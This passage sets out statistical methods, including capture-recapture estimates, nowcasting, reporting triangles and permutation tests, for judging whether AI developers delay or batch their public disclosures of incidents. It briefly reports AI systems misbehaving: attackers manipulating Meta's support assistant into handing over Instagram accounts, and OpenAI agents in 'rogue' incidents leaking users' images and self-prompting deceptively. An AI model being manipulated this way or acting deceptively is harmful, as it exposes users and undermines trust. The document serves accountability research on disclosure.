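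So it's fairly safe to conclude that listed companies rarely name AI incidents in their filings, but this doesn't show that they hid them. Every incident in both samples was already public, usually because a newspaper had reported it, and most were probably too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. Neither study claims that any company broke the law. AI developers also usually announce their incidents on company blogs or in press releases that are not filed with the SEC, and Chincholikar and Chawla did not search these.

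The studies provide even less evidence about timing. Chincholikar and Chawla searched over periods of different lengths, and their percentages imply that 3 of the 7 disclosures came within six months and the other 4 within the next six. Extending the search to two years found no more. This suggests that an incident absent from the filings after a year is likely to stay absent, although less than a year had passed since some of the newest incidents. But the filing date depends mostly on the company's reporting calendar. Companies add new AI risks when they write their annual reports, and 27% of these additions in the larger study came in the first quarter of 2024. Only 6% of the additions followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year.

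A case at Meta shows why detection dates matter. From 17 April 2026, hackers tricked the company's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. In its quarterly report of 30 April, Meta wrote that its AI efforts "have introduced" additional risks, changed from "may introduce" in the January report, but it did not mention the attack. Neither study has a detection date, so neither can show whether Meta left the attack out or did not yet know about it.

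Errors in the occurrence date can reverse the order of events. When Allmendinger and colleagues used the database's date instead of the date the harm began, 106 more incidents appeared to have had a prior warning, because some filings came after the harm began but before the database's date.

The filings are of little use for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the SEC registrants in the larger study, but OpenAI had more incidents in the merged databases than any registrant except Alphabet.

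### Records the developer does not control

To find the missing dates, an analyst needs records from someone other than the developer or a journalist who relied on the developer. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research in which outside observers could see cyberattacks before the company disclosed them, or could see attacks that never appeared in its filings. AI incidents that involve outside systems leave similar traces.

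The affected party's server logs are the best evidence of when an incident occurred. They show when a model's requests arrived, as the police's copy of the false tip did, and the developer can't revise them. But they don't show when the developer noticed. A complaint from the affected party or an outside researcher's email describing a flaw can help establish that, because the developer can't claim ignorance after receiving it. If a researcher wrote to a company on 3 March about an incident and the company announced it on 20 June as a recent discovery, the email would show that the company had had the information for at least 109 days.

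Staff reports can reveal earlier dates than other sources. An engineer's message in an internal channel or an entry in a bug tracker may be the only record of when an incident was detected, and former employees sometimes make such records public. These reports are also the most selective evidence, because people leak what angers them, and a colleague's suspicion on a certain date is weaker evidence than a confirmed finding. A date from a leaked message is best treated as the earliest possible detection date until other evidence supports it.

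### Estimating the total from two lists

Two independent but incomplete lists of the same set of incidents can also be used to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose outside researchers document n₁ = 30 incidents involving one developer's agents in a year. The developer discloses n₂ = 20, and m = 12 incidents are on both lists. The developer has disclosed 12 of the researchers' 30, or 40%. If it discloses incidents without regard to whether researchers found them, it should also have disclosed about 40% of all incidents. Its 20 disclosures are then 40% of the total, which must be about 50. In general:

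N = n₁n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 of the estimated 50 remain unknown. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 7.

The larger problem is that the lists are seldom independent. Researchers usually tell the developer what they have found, and the developer may publish it for that reason. Suppose the developer learned of 5 of the 12 shared incidents only from researchers. Without those reports, the developer's list would have had 15 incidents and the overlap would have been 7, for an estimate of about 64. The reports therefore lowered the estimate from 64 to 50. The estimate can also be too high if the developer doesn't announce incidents that researchers have already published, because this shrinks the overlap.

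If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that an incident gets on each list and p₁₂ is the chance that it gets on both, the formula gives roughly N × p₁p₂ / p₁₂. This equals N only when p₁₂ = p₁p₂. Incidents that are easy to find tend to be on both lists, which raises p₁₂ and makes the estimate too low. Incidents that leave no trace outside the company and that the company would never disclose can't get on either list, so the estimate leaves them out.

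AIID and AIAAIC would be a poor pair for this purpose. Both depend on the same press coverage, and Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had itself submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in AIID. Missed matches would also inflate the estimate. Allmendinger and colleagues told their model to keep two records apart whenever it was unsure they described the same incident, which helps avoid deleting real events. But if that rule missed 4 of the 12 matches in the example, the overlap would fall to 8 and the estimate would rise from 50 to 75. A better pair would be the developer's own disclosures and the logs of organisations whose systems its models reached, provided those organisations found the intrusions themselves rather than learning of them from the developer.

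## Measuring reporting delay when recent reports are still missing

Some incidents that have already happened won't be reported until next year, because the developer is still investigating them or hasn't found them yet. Insurers have the same problem with claims, and epidemiologists with infections. Both use past reporting delays to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported, and the same method can help show whether a developer's disclosures have slowed down.

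### Why recent months look better than they were

Suppose an analyst downloads a list of AI incidents on 31 March. An incident from 1 March can be on the list only if it became public within 30 days, while an incident from the previous March had a year to become public. The data are right-truncated, meaning they lack incidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. The gap is wider if the list is a database, because a report can take months to enter one, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out.

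Right truncation makes the count for recent months too low, so AI systems seem to be getting safer. It also makes delays look shorter, because the list includes only those recent incidents that became public quickly. A developer that starts to hold back its more awkward reports will therefore seem, at first, to be disclosing faster.

When recent reports are missing, a rising trend can look like a falling one. In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied breaches that companies reported to the attorneys general of eight US states. The raw counts fell after 2020, but the counts adjusted for breaches not yet reported rose.

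The correction depends on the delay distribution, F(d). This is the share of incidents that become public within a time d of happening, out of all those that ever become public. If an incident month has age a, the list should contain about a share F(a) of its incidents so far, so

estimated total = observed count / F(a)

If 40% of incidents become public within a month, and the list has 6 incidents that are a month old, the estimated total for incidents of that age is 6 / 0.4 = 15. But the 40% has to be estimated from the same incomplete list.

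### Filling in a reporting triangle

Analysts usually arrange the data by when incidents happened and how long they took to become public. At the end of March, the table for an imaginary group of developers might be:

| Month of occurrence | Public in the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| February | 6 | 4 | not yet known | 10 |
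| March | 5 | not yet known | not yet known | 5 |

The known numbers form a reporting triangle. Insurers most often fill in the rest with a method called the chain ladder, which *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) describes. It uses running totals, which are 4, 7 and 10 for January and 6 and 10 for February. To find how much the total typically grows in the first month, the analyst adds up the months for which both numbers are known:

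(7 + 10) / (4 + 6) = 1.7

Only January has a known third month, so the second growth factor is 10 / 7, or about 1.43. February still has the second period of growth to come, and March has both:

February: 10 × 1.43 = 14.3
March: 5 × 1.7 × 1.43 = 12.1

Incidents appear to have halved in March based on the raw totals of 10, 10 and 5, but the corrected totals are 10, 14.3 and 12.1, so March appears worse than January.

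The growth factors also give the delay distribution, F. It is 1 / (1.7 × 1.43) = 0.41 for the month of occurrence, 1 / 1.43 = 0.70 after one month and 1 after two. Dividing 5 by 0.41 gives the same 12.1 for March. In the raw data, 15 of the 25 incidents (60%) became public in the month they happened, and the average delay was 0.52 months. After correction, the share is 41% and the average is 0.89 months.

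These estimates assume that no January incident takes more than two months to become public, and that February and March will follow January's pattern. They also depend heavily on a few reports. If one more January incident had become public in March, the estimate for February would be 15.7 instead of 14.3.

### A correction for cyber incidents

Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, applied the same idea to attacks and breaches at US companies, which are probably closer to AI incidents than insurance claims are. They used the date each event occurred and the date somebody reported it.

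Their algorithm starts with the longest delay and works down. In the example, the longest possible delay is two months, so F(2) is set at 1. Three incidents took two months, and only January's ten were old enough to do so, which gives a share of 3 / 10 = 0.3. That leaves F(1) = 0.7. Seven incidents took one month. They came from January, with 10 incidents, and February, with an estimated 10 / 0.7 = 14.3, so their share is 7 / 24.3 = 0.29. That leaves F(0) = 0.41, the same as the chain ladder's answer. In general, the share with delay d is

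f(d) = incidents with delay d / estimated total of incidents at least d old

Sangari and Dallal merged data from several databases. They treated two records as one event if both matched the same company and had occurrence dates within a week of each other. They had to leave out events without an occurrence date. Many other events had what looked like a placeholder date of 1 January, so Sangari and Dallal excluded these while developing the method and later spread them across the year.

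They then tested whether delays had stayed the same by running the algorithm on different two-year windows. The results for December 2012 and December 2016 differed, so using one delay distribution F for the whole period would have been wrong. Each distribution had one peak near zero and another at a much longer delay. They fitted an exponential curve to the quick reports and a normal curve to the slow ones, and refitted both as they moved the window forward a month at a time.

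The fit gave most weight to short delays, where errors in F change the corrected count the most. Using 0.06 for F when the true value is 0.03 halves the corrected count, while using 0.96 instead of 0.93 hardly changes it. Recent windows contained little data, so Sangari and Dallal kept the curve for each one close to the curve for the previous window.

Between 8% and 18% of events were in the quick group. Their average delay was under 60 days until early 2016 but rose to about 140 days by early 2018, while the slow group's delays changed little. Sangari and Dallal suggest that companies discovered the quick group's events almost immediately, but this is a guess because they had no discovery dates. The rise in average delay could mean slower detection or slower disclosure.

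To check the correction, they used the counts known in December 2017 to predict the counts a year later. The predictions were close for older months but too low for recent ones. When they repeated the test a year later, the predictions were generally too high, except for the most recent months. In both years, the corrected counts had risen since 2016 while the raw counts had fallen, and insurers' reports also pointed to a rise. The method therefore seems more reliable for estimating the direction of a trend than the number of missing incidents.

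*Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) used breach notices to California's attorney general to split reporting delay into the time a company took to identify a breach and the time it then took to notify people. Both times were heavily skewed, with averages far above the medians. Dates were missing for 11% of the data.

### When the delays themselves change

Epidemiologists call an estimate of current totals from incomplete reports a nowcast. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes one that allows delays to change over time. The average delay between a person falling ill and the local health authority recording the case rose from 5.4 to 8.8 days within three weeks, so a fixed F would soon have been out of date.

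Their model jointly estimates the expected number of people falling ill each day and the chance that a case still unreported after a given number of days is reported the next day. The expected number can drift up or down from the day before. In the triangle above, the equivalent monthly chance is 41% in the month of occurrence. Of the remaining 59%, about half (0.29 / 0.59) become public a month later. Günther and colleagues let the daily reporting chances change gradually, with a new trend every two weeks, and adjusted them for the day of the week.

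In a test on artificial data with known true numbers and changing delays, a version of the model with fixed delays gave 95% intervals that contained the true number only 53% of the time, compared with 95% for a version that let delays change. On the real Bavarian data, the intervals from two versions that let delays change contained the true number 82% and 90% of the time. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes a simpler way to allow for changing delays, which is to fit the model only to the most recent days.

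Neither approach helps much with the last few days. Günther and colleagues warn that when few reports have arrived, it is hard to tell a fall in cases from a slowdown in reporting. For AI incidents, this means an analyst can't detect deferral from the counts until the late reports arrive.

The Bavarian analysis's way of filling in missing dates would be risky to copy for AI incidents. Only 45% of cases had a usable date of illness, so the researchers estimated the other dates from similar cases. A patient's date is often missing because a health office is overworked, but a developer may leave out a detection date because it is embarrassing. Estimating that date from more open developers' reports would make the secretive developer's delay look normal.

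### How deferral would show up

Once late reports have arrived, deferral can show up in a developer's lags from detection to disclosure in two ways. Suppose the first five lags were 12, 15, 18, 20 and 25 days. If every report then has to wait for a new monthly approval, the next five might be 42, 45, 48, 50 and 55 days, which shifts the whole distribution by 30 days. If the developer instead delays reports of only the awkward incidents, the next five might be 12, 15, 18, 140 and 190 days. The average then rises from 18 to 75 days but the median stays at 18, so an analyst who compared only medians would miss the long tail.

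A fair comparison of reporting lags between two periods allows incidents in both the same amount of time to become public. Suppose an analyst in October 2026 compares incidents that a developer detected in early 2025 with those it detected in early 2026. The older incidents have had more than 18 months to become public, but some of the newer ones have had only six. The analyst should therefore count only lags of up to six months in both groups. This excludes longer deferrals, so the analyst should check the newer group again later.

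Comparing a developer with its peers helps to rule out causes that affect everyone, such as a new law. But peers may have different kinds of incidents. In Avanzi and colleagues' data, companies reported about 90% of smaller breaches within a year, compared with 80% of larger ones. A developer with more serious incidents than its rivals might also take longer to report them, perhaps because they are harder to investigate or because it is more reluctant to disclose them.

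Several other changes can produce a shift or a long tail:

| Change at the developer | Lag from occurrence to disclosure | Lag from detection to disclosure | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Longer | Longer | Evidence that a report was ready earlier |
| Better detection | Usually shorter, but longer for old incidents it uncovers | Little change | The date the new monitoring began |
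| Search of old logs | Long tail | Little change, unless the search finds too many to investigate at once | Many detection dates close together |
| Wider definition of an incident | Long tail if it covers past events | Long tail if staff already knew of those events | Determination dates soon after the new definition |
| Harder investigations or too few staff | Longer | Longer | Records of work on each incident |

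If the analyst has detection dates, the main explanations for a long lag, other than deferral, are a change in what the developer counts as an incident and a slow investigation. A developer that decides in June to count an event its staff noticed in January will show a five-month lag, even though the event was not an incident under its old rules.

The triangle can help identify a log search. Reports that arrive in the same month lie on a diagonal, such as the 3, 4 and 5 that arrived in March. A one-off search adds reports to one diagonal, while a lasting slowdown changes every row from a certain month onwards. Avanzi and colleagues' model has separate terms for unusual reporting quarters and gradual changes in delay. Batching can also produce a large diagonal, and identifying it requires a test of the disclosure dates.

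An analyst who ignores the search will get the wrong totals too. Suppose that in March the developers searched their logs and disclosed ten more January incidents. The second growth factor would rise from 1.43 to 20 / 7 = 2.86, and the estimates for February and March would double to 28.6 and 24.3. If the search had already covered February and March and found nothing more, the incidents added to those estimates would not exist.

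### How many incidents a usable estimate needs

No minimum number of completed incidents suits every case, but a rough calculation shows how the number affects the estimate. Suppose the true value of F at some age is 0.5, meaning half of incidents are reported by that age. With about 25 completed incidents, the 95% margin of error is 20 percentage points, so 10 observed incidents could mean a total of 14 to 33. With about 100, the margin is 10 points and the range is 17 to 25. These ranges leave out the randomness in the 10 recent reports.

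Detecting a change in one developer's conduct also takes more data than most analysts will have. If the share of incidents the developer discloses within 30 days of detection falls from 80% to 50%, an analyst would need about 40 incidents from each period to have an 80% chance of finding the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

Even large datasets become sparse when researchers divide them into groups. Avanzi and colleagues gave less weight to groups that averaged fewer than five reports per cell in their quarterly triangles, because results for those groups were hard to interpret. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using data that covers three times the longest delay. If AI incidents can take a year to become public, that requires three years of data, and a developer's monitoring and disclosure policies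 will probably have changed in that time.

Using the whole industry's reporting delays for a developer with few incidents can make estimates of its missing reports less accurate. Johnson and colleagues tried the equivalent with German COVID-19 data, using national delays for each age group. Errors rose by 14% overall and more than doubled for children under five, the group with the fewest cases. Reports for these children arrived faster than the national average, so the method overestimated how many were still to come. An analyst who used industry-wide delays for a developer that reports quickly would likewise overestimate its unreported incidents.

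Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a nowcast to the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They found a mean delay between incident and report of 170 days for autonomous vehicles, and a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. The medians are closer, since the curve they fitted to the vehicle delays implies a median of about 17 days. A few very late reports, perhaps including follow-up articles, raised the mean. The paper assumes that delays did not change over time and leaves changing delays to future work.

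Johnson and colleagues had only 75 vehicle incidents over more than ten years, and 57% of months had none. The simple correction divides each month's count by F, so a count of zero stays zero. They adjust for this, but no adjustment can get much information from a month with no incidents.

For a single developer, it usually makes more sense to examine each lag separately, though ranking the lags can sometimes help. If a developer's three most recently detected incidents all took longer to disclose than any of the five before them, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 56. This calculation is valid only if the analyst chose where to divide the incidents before looking at the lags, and it can't show whether the developer deferred disclosure or the later incidents were harder to investigate.

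### Incidents that never become public

F describes only incidents that eventually become public, so the correction can't recover the others. Suppose 20 incidents happened in January and developers permanently concealed half of them. The other ten became public in groups of 4, 3 and 3. If developers also concealed half of the February and March incidents, the triangle, growth factors and estimates would be the same as before, but every estimate would be half the true number.

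As with raw database counts, the trend is still accurate if the share of incidents concealed stays constant, but a developer that starts concealing more will seem to have become safer even after the correction.

Abraham and colleagues' vehicle data suggest how serious this problem can be. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days, so the researchers could compare the AI Incident Database with a mandatory record. The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised this to 0.20, still not statistically significant, so delay explains little of the mismatch. Some of it must come from coverage, since the database includes other states and incidents that were not collisions. Most minor collisions also probably never make the news, and correcting for delay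 cannot recover them.

A very long deferral causes the same problem until it ends. Sangari and Dallal mention a breach at the hotel company Marriott that began in 2014 and became public in 2018. An analyst in 2016 could have estimated F perfectly for delays of up to two years and still had no way of knowing about this breach. Some analysts also exclude such cases deliberately. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) left out breaches that took more than a year to become public (IBNR means "incurred but not reported"). This makes the model easier to fit, but it removes the cases that matter most to an analyst looking for deferral.

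## Statistical tests for grouped disclosures

The correction for missing reports treats each incident's delay separately, but batching links the delays of several incidents. To detect batching, an analyst has to compare the incidents' disclosure dates and work out how often they would fall so close together by chance.

### Disclosures that nobody coordinates

A statistical test starts from a null model, which describes the data an analyst would expect if the suspected effect did not exist. In the null model for a test of grouped disclosures, incidents happen independently at a steady rate, and each becomes public after a delay that doesn't depend on when the incident happened or on the delays of other incidents. Disclosures then also arrive independently at a steady rate, because the delays only move incidents to later dates.

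Independent disclosures can still look grouped. If a developer averages one a month, about 37% of months will have none, and there is a 63% chance that at least one month of the year will have three or more.

No real developer fits the null model exactly, because incidents become more frequent as more people use its AI systems, and staff investigate related incidents together. Rejecting the null model therefore shows that the disclosures were linked, but the link could have many causes.

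### The index of dispersion

The simplest test needs only the number of disclosures in each month. It uses the index of dispersion, which is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. The index should be about 1 under the null model and higher if disclosures are grouped.

Suppose a developer discloses six incidents in March, six in September and none in the other ten months. The mean is 1, so two months differ from it by 5 and ten months differ from it by 1:

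variance = (2 × 5² + 10 × 1²) / 11 = 60 / 11 = 5.45

index = 5.45 / 1 = 5.45

The analyst tests whether an index of 5.45 is too high for chance by multiplying it by 11, the number of months minus one, and comparing the product, 60, with a chi-square distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. Under the null model, the product would exceed 19.7 (an index of 1.79) only 5% of the time.

Under the chi-square distribution, the probability of a value of 60 or more is about 1 in 100 million, but this approximation is poor when the average count is so low. Counting all the ways to spread 12 disclosures over 12 months gives a probability of about 1 in a million, which is still too low for chance to be a plausible explanation.

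However, the incidents themselves may be grouped. A misconfigured test might cause six incidents in a week. So the analyst should also calculate the index for occurrence dates, and for detection dates if the developer has published them.

| Occurrence dates | Detection dates | Disclosure dates | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Spread out | Grouped | Batching, including publication on a fixed schedule |
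| Spread out | Grouped | Grouped | A retrospective review |
| Grouped | Grouped | Grouped | One cause behind several incidents |
| Grouped | Grouped or spread out | Spread out | Separate investigations and reports |

Independent delays tend to spread out a group of incidents. If six incidents happened in March and six in September, and each was equally likely to become public in the same month or either of the next two, the index would fall from 5.45 for occurrence dates to about 1.8 on average for disclosure dates. If the disclosure index is still 5.45, the delays within each group were probably linked, which could happen if a single investigation covered each group.

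A trend can also produce a high index without any batching. Suppose a developer discloses one incident a month for six months and then seven a month for the next six, because many more people are using its models. The index is 2.45, and an index at least that high would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time if the rate were steady. Splitting the year where usage changed would remove the problem in this example, but if there are few disclosures, each part may have too few to test.

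Combining developers has the opposite effect. If the developer with two groups of six accounts for 12 of an industry's 120 disclosures, and the other 108 have an index of 1, the expected index for the industry is only

(12 × 5.45 + 108 × 1) / 120 = 1.45

This is below the 5% threshold, so an analyst who tested only the industry's total could easily miss the batching.

### Shuffling the delays

A permutation test deals with grouped incidents more directly. It requires an occurrence date and a disclosure date for each incident. The analyst keeps the occurrence dates, shuffles the lags between occurrence and disclosure among the incidents, and adds each lag to its new occurrence date. This gives a set of disclosure dates that could have arisen if the lags were unrelated to one another. After many shuffles, the analyst counts how often the result is at least as grouped as the real data. One simple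 measure of grouping is the largest number of incidents disclosed on the same day.

Suppose six incidents happen on days 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the developer discloses all of them on day 120. The lags are 120, 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 days. Of the 720 ways to assign these lags to the incidents, only the original assignment puts all six disclosures on one day. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null model, is therefore 1/720, or 0.0014.

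With more incidents there are too many assignments to list, so analysts use a random sample. If b of m random shuffles are at least as grouped as the real data, it's tempting to report b/m. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this understates the p-value and recommend

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. If none of 999 shuffles is grouped at least as strongly as the real data, the p-value is 0.001, not zero.

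Right truncation makes some shuffles impossible. An incident that happened 30 days before the analyst collected the data can't be given a lag of 100 days, because it would not yet be public. Efron and Petrosian address a similar problem in *Nonparametric Methods for Doubly Truncated Data* with quasars, which astronomers can see only within certain limits of brightness. They use only "observable" permutations, in which every value stays within the limits for its new position. In their artificial example with seven points, only 78 of the 5,040 permutations qualify.

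For AI incidents, the analyst can count the possible shuffles by starting with the longest lag. The number of incidents old enough to have had that lag is the number of places it can go. The next longest lag can go to any incident old enough for it, minus the one already taken, and so on. Multiplying these numbers gives the total. For the batch of six, it depends on how long the analyst waited before collecting the data:

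| Days from the batch to data collection | Possible shuffles | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 32 | 0.031 |
| 40 | 162 | 0.006 |
| 100 or more | 720 | 0.0014 |

An analyst who tests the batch ten days after its release learns nothing, because the newest incident can be given only its own lag. That leaves the second newest with only its own lag, and so on up to the oldest. After a few months, the same batch becomes strong evidence of grouping, even if the developer discloses nothing more.

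The test also assumes that any lag could have ended on any day. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (2020), a study of Swedish death reports, found that delays varied with weekdays and holidays. AI developers probably also disclose little on weekends. Shuffling the lags puts some disclosures on weekends, which spreads them over more days than the developer normally uses and makes the real dates look more grouped by comparison. Counting disclosures by week reduces this problem. If the developer changed its disclosure policy, the analyst should shuffle the lags from before and after the change separately.

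A retrospective review can also produce a low p-value. To account for this, the analyst can keep the detection dates fixed and shuffle only the lags from detection to disclosure. If a search on day 110 found all six incidents in the example, each lag is 10 days. Every shuffle then gives the same disclosure dates, so the p-value rises from 0.0014 to 1, and the detection dates fully explain why the disclosures came together.

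### The falling staircase

If a developer holds incidents and discloses them together, the one detected first has waited longest. Suppose it detects incidents on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May and publishes all three on 15 May. The lags from detection to disclosure are 75, 44 and 14 days. Plotted against detection date, the lags lie on a straight line that falls by one day per day. If the developer does this every quarter, the chart will have a new line for each release.

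Within one batch, this pattern follows from arithmetic. If D is the shared disclosure date and t is the date of detection or occurrence, then

lag = D − t

so the lag must fall by one day whenever t is one day later. A fitted line will have a slope of exactly −1 and a perfect correlation, even if chance alone brought the disclosures together. The slope tells the analyst nothing that the shared disclosure date didn't already show.

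Comparing lags from occurrence to disclosure with lags from detection to disclosure helps show whether a developer held back incidents it knew about. When incidents are disclosed together, the lag from occurrence is one day shorter for each day later an incident occurred. If the developer found them all in a retrospective review, the lags from detection are all about the same. If the lags from detection also get shorter for later incidents, the developer knew of some incidents well before others and published none of them until the end.

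The height of the detection staircase gives a rough estimate of how long the developer may have held reports back. In the example, the newest incident took 14 days to investigate and publish. If the oldest also needed only 14 days, it was ready on 15 March, and the developer held it back for 61 days. This assumption may be wrong, because the oldest incident may have been the hardest to understand. The analyst can check it against similar incidents that the developer published separately.

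OpenAI published six reports together on 16 September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The discovery dates listed in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, which are 114, 69 and 38 days before publication. Using occurrence dates instead could be misleading. In October, OpenAI added four June incidents to its list, but it had not known about three of them until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

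An analyst can also look for staircases across a developer's whole record by checking whether later incidents tend to have shorter lags. Right truncation creates the same tendency, because recent incidents with long lags are still missing from the record. Statisticians therefore test for quasi-independence, which means that two quantities are unrelated within the range where both can be observed. *A general class of quasi-independence tests for left-truncated right-censored data* (Choi, Tsai and Paik, 2017) explains the concept.

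One way to test for grouped disclosure is to compare only pairs of incidents in which each could have had the other's lag and still been disclosed before the data end. If the data end on 1 October, an incident detected on 1 June with a lag of 100 days can't be paired with one detected on 1 September, because the newer incident could have had a lag of at most 30 days. Without grouping, the newer incident should have the shorter lag in about half of the remaining pairs. If it has the shorter lag in nearly all of them, truncation doesn't explain the pattern.

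This adjustment can change the result considerably. In Efron and Petrosian's data on 210 quasars, brightness seemed to rise strongly with redshift (a measure of distance), but most of that relationship came from the limits on what astronomers could see, and a much weaker one remained after the adjustment. A developer that is gradually speeding up its disclosures would also fail the test, because its newer incidents really do have shorter lags. The analyst can distinguish this from batching on the chart, since lags that shorten through gradual improvement don't jump back up after each release.

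### Deadlines and convenient detection dates

If a law sets a deadline, an analyst can check whether reports bunch just before it. This test needs the notification date and the date from which the deadline is counted. Suppose developers must notify a regulator within 15 days of detection, and 20 reports arrive from day 10 through day 15, four in the first three days and 16 in the last three. If each report were equally likely to arrive in either half, 16 or more would arrive in the second half only 0.6% of the time.

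This suggests that the deadline affected when developers reported, but it doesn't show whether they reported earlier or later as a result. Some may have had a report ready on day 6 and waited. Others may have needed 20 days and hurried to finish in 15. To tell which happened, the analyst needs lags from before the law took effect or from developers it doesn't cover. Waiting would reduce the number of reports in the first ten days or so, while hurrying would reduce the number after day 15.

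Many people also finish work just before it is due, so bunching is weak evidence that a developer acted in bad faith. A report on day 15 is legal in any case. The test is probably more useful to the people who set the deadline, because it shows whether developers treat the maximum time as the normal time.

A developer can also make a late report look prompt by recording a later detection date. Suppose an engineer noticed an incident on 1 March, but the developer records 20 June as the detection date and notifies the regulator on 24 June. The recorded lag is 4 days, although the true lag is 115. If the reporting period starts when the developer determines that it has to report, the developer can postpone that determination instead, which is even harder for outsiders to check.

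A long lag from occurrence to detection, followed by an unusually short lag from detection to notification, is one sign that a developer has recorded detection as later than it was. The analyst can compare the lag from detection to notification for incidents that only the developer can date with the lag for those where an outsider's email or complaint fixes the detection date. Suppose the developer notified the regulator 9, 12, 13 and 14 days after learning of four incidents from outsiders, but 1, 2, 2 and 3 days after the recorded detection of four incidents it says it found itself. If the lags for both kinds of incident followed the same distribution, the four shortest would all belong to the second kind only once in 70 times.

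Staff may take longer to investigate a complaint than an incident they find in their own logs, because they have to reconstruct the event from someone else's records. When they find the incident themselves, they may already have most of what they need. A search of old logs may also find many examples of a failure that staff have already investigated. The Philadelphia tip had a long lag before its recorded detection, but the nine days that followed were not especially short. A regulator that suspects a false detection date should ask for the log entry, message or alert that first mentioned the incident.

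### Fridays, launches, share offerings and rivals

The last test compares disclosure dates with the dates of other events. The analyst marks certain days on a calendar, works out what share of announcements would normally fall on them, and counts how many do. Each announcement should count once, however many incidents it contains. If a developer discloses six incidents in one announcement, the probability that it falls on a Friday is about 1 in 5, because the developer chose only one date. Counting each incident separately would wrongly give 1 in 15,625 (one fifth to the power of six).

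Suppose four of a developer's five incident announcements came on Fridays. If every weekday were equally likely, the probability of four or more Friday announcements would be 0.7%. But if the developer publishes 40% of all its news on Fridays, the probability is 8.7%. The developer's own habits are the better baseline because, as Vedrashko describes, companies that announce on Fridays differ from other companies.

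The analyst also has to decide in advance which Friday announcements count. Michaely and colleagues found opportunistic timing of earnings news only on Friday evenings, so including Friday mornings may hide an effect. A study quoted on Marginal Revolution found that drug-safety alerts issued on a Friday were 12% to 51% less likely to get any news coverage. An AI developer could benefit from the same lack of attention without having planned it.

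Disclosures that coincide with model launches often do so because they appear in system cards, which come out with new models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, took 24 incidents from public sources for its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for one model, Mythos Preview. These disclosures would coincide with launches even if Anthropic never considered how much attention they would get. An analyst should leave system-card disclosures out of this test and examine separately how long before the launch the company knew about each incident.

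A company makes its first share offering only once, so an analyst cannot average over repeated offerings. Whether disclosures cluster before or after the offering can still be informative. A company selling shares has to tell buyers about material risks, which could lead it to disclose incidents shortly before the sale. A company that held back bad news to protect the share price would disclose little before the sale and more afterwards.

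The analyst can mark the two weeks after each disclosure by a rival. If rivals made three announcements in a year and the two-week periods don't overlap, the periods cover 42 days, or 11.5% of the year. Three or more of a developer's five announcements would fall within these periods by chance about 1.3% of the time.

Car recalls are grouped in a similar way. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study by Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball and colleagues, found that one recall tends to prompt others soon afterwards. The Kelley School of Business reports that 73% of recalls came in clusters, which on average lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. Ball inferred that carmakers delay recalls, "either consciously or unconsciously", until they can announce them among others, which reduces the fall in their share price. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, calls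 these delays unnecessary.

Frequent recalls will form some clusters by chance, so the 73% figure is not enough to show that carmakers waited to announce theirs. Carmakers also buy parts from the same suppliers, so one defective part can lead several of them to announce recalls within weeks of each other. The smaller fall in share price gives carmakers a reason to wait, but to show that they did, researchers would need to know when each carmaker discovered its defect.

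### Three disclosures in one week

Most developers have disclosed so few incidents that an analyst may have only one small group to test. Suppose a developer discloses three incidents in 26 weeks, all in the same week. If the disclosures were independent and every week were equally likely, the first could fall in any week, and each of the other two would have a 1 in 26 chance of joining it:

1/26 × 1/26 = 1/676 = 0.0015

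This is strong evidence against independence, but 1 in 676 is not the probability that the developer acted in good faith. The calculation assumes that nothing linked the disclosures, and a developer acting in good faith can easily have linked them. If one retrospective review found all three incidents, the developer would almost certainly have disclosed them in the same week.

Suppose that, before seeing the disclosure dates, the analyst thought a retrospective review was twice as likely as deliberate batching. Either would produce grouped disclosures, so the disclosure dates don't favour one explanation over the other. The analyst should still think a review is twice as likely, however small the p-value is. That should change only with evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as detection dates that are weeks apart.

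Repeated groups of disclosures can also come from a review. In September 2026, Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, relaying the Guardian, reported that OpenAI was still finding unknown incidents in its logs and expected the review to take months. Such a review could produce a new group every few weeks.

Even with complete detection dates, a test can show at most that the developer knew about an incident and published it later than similar ones, not what anyone intended. A manager may have postponed the report to protect the share price, or it may have sat in an overworked lawyer's queue. To distinguish these, an investigator needs messages, drafts, approval records or testimony.

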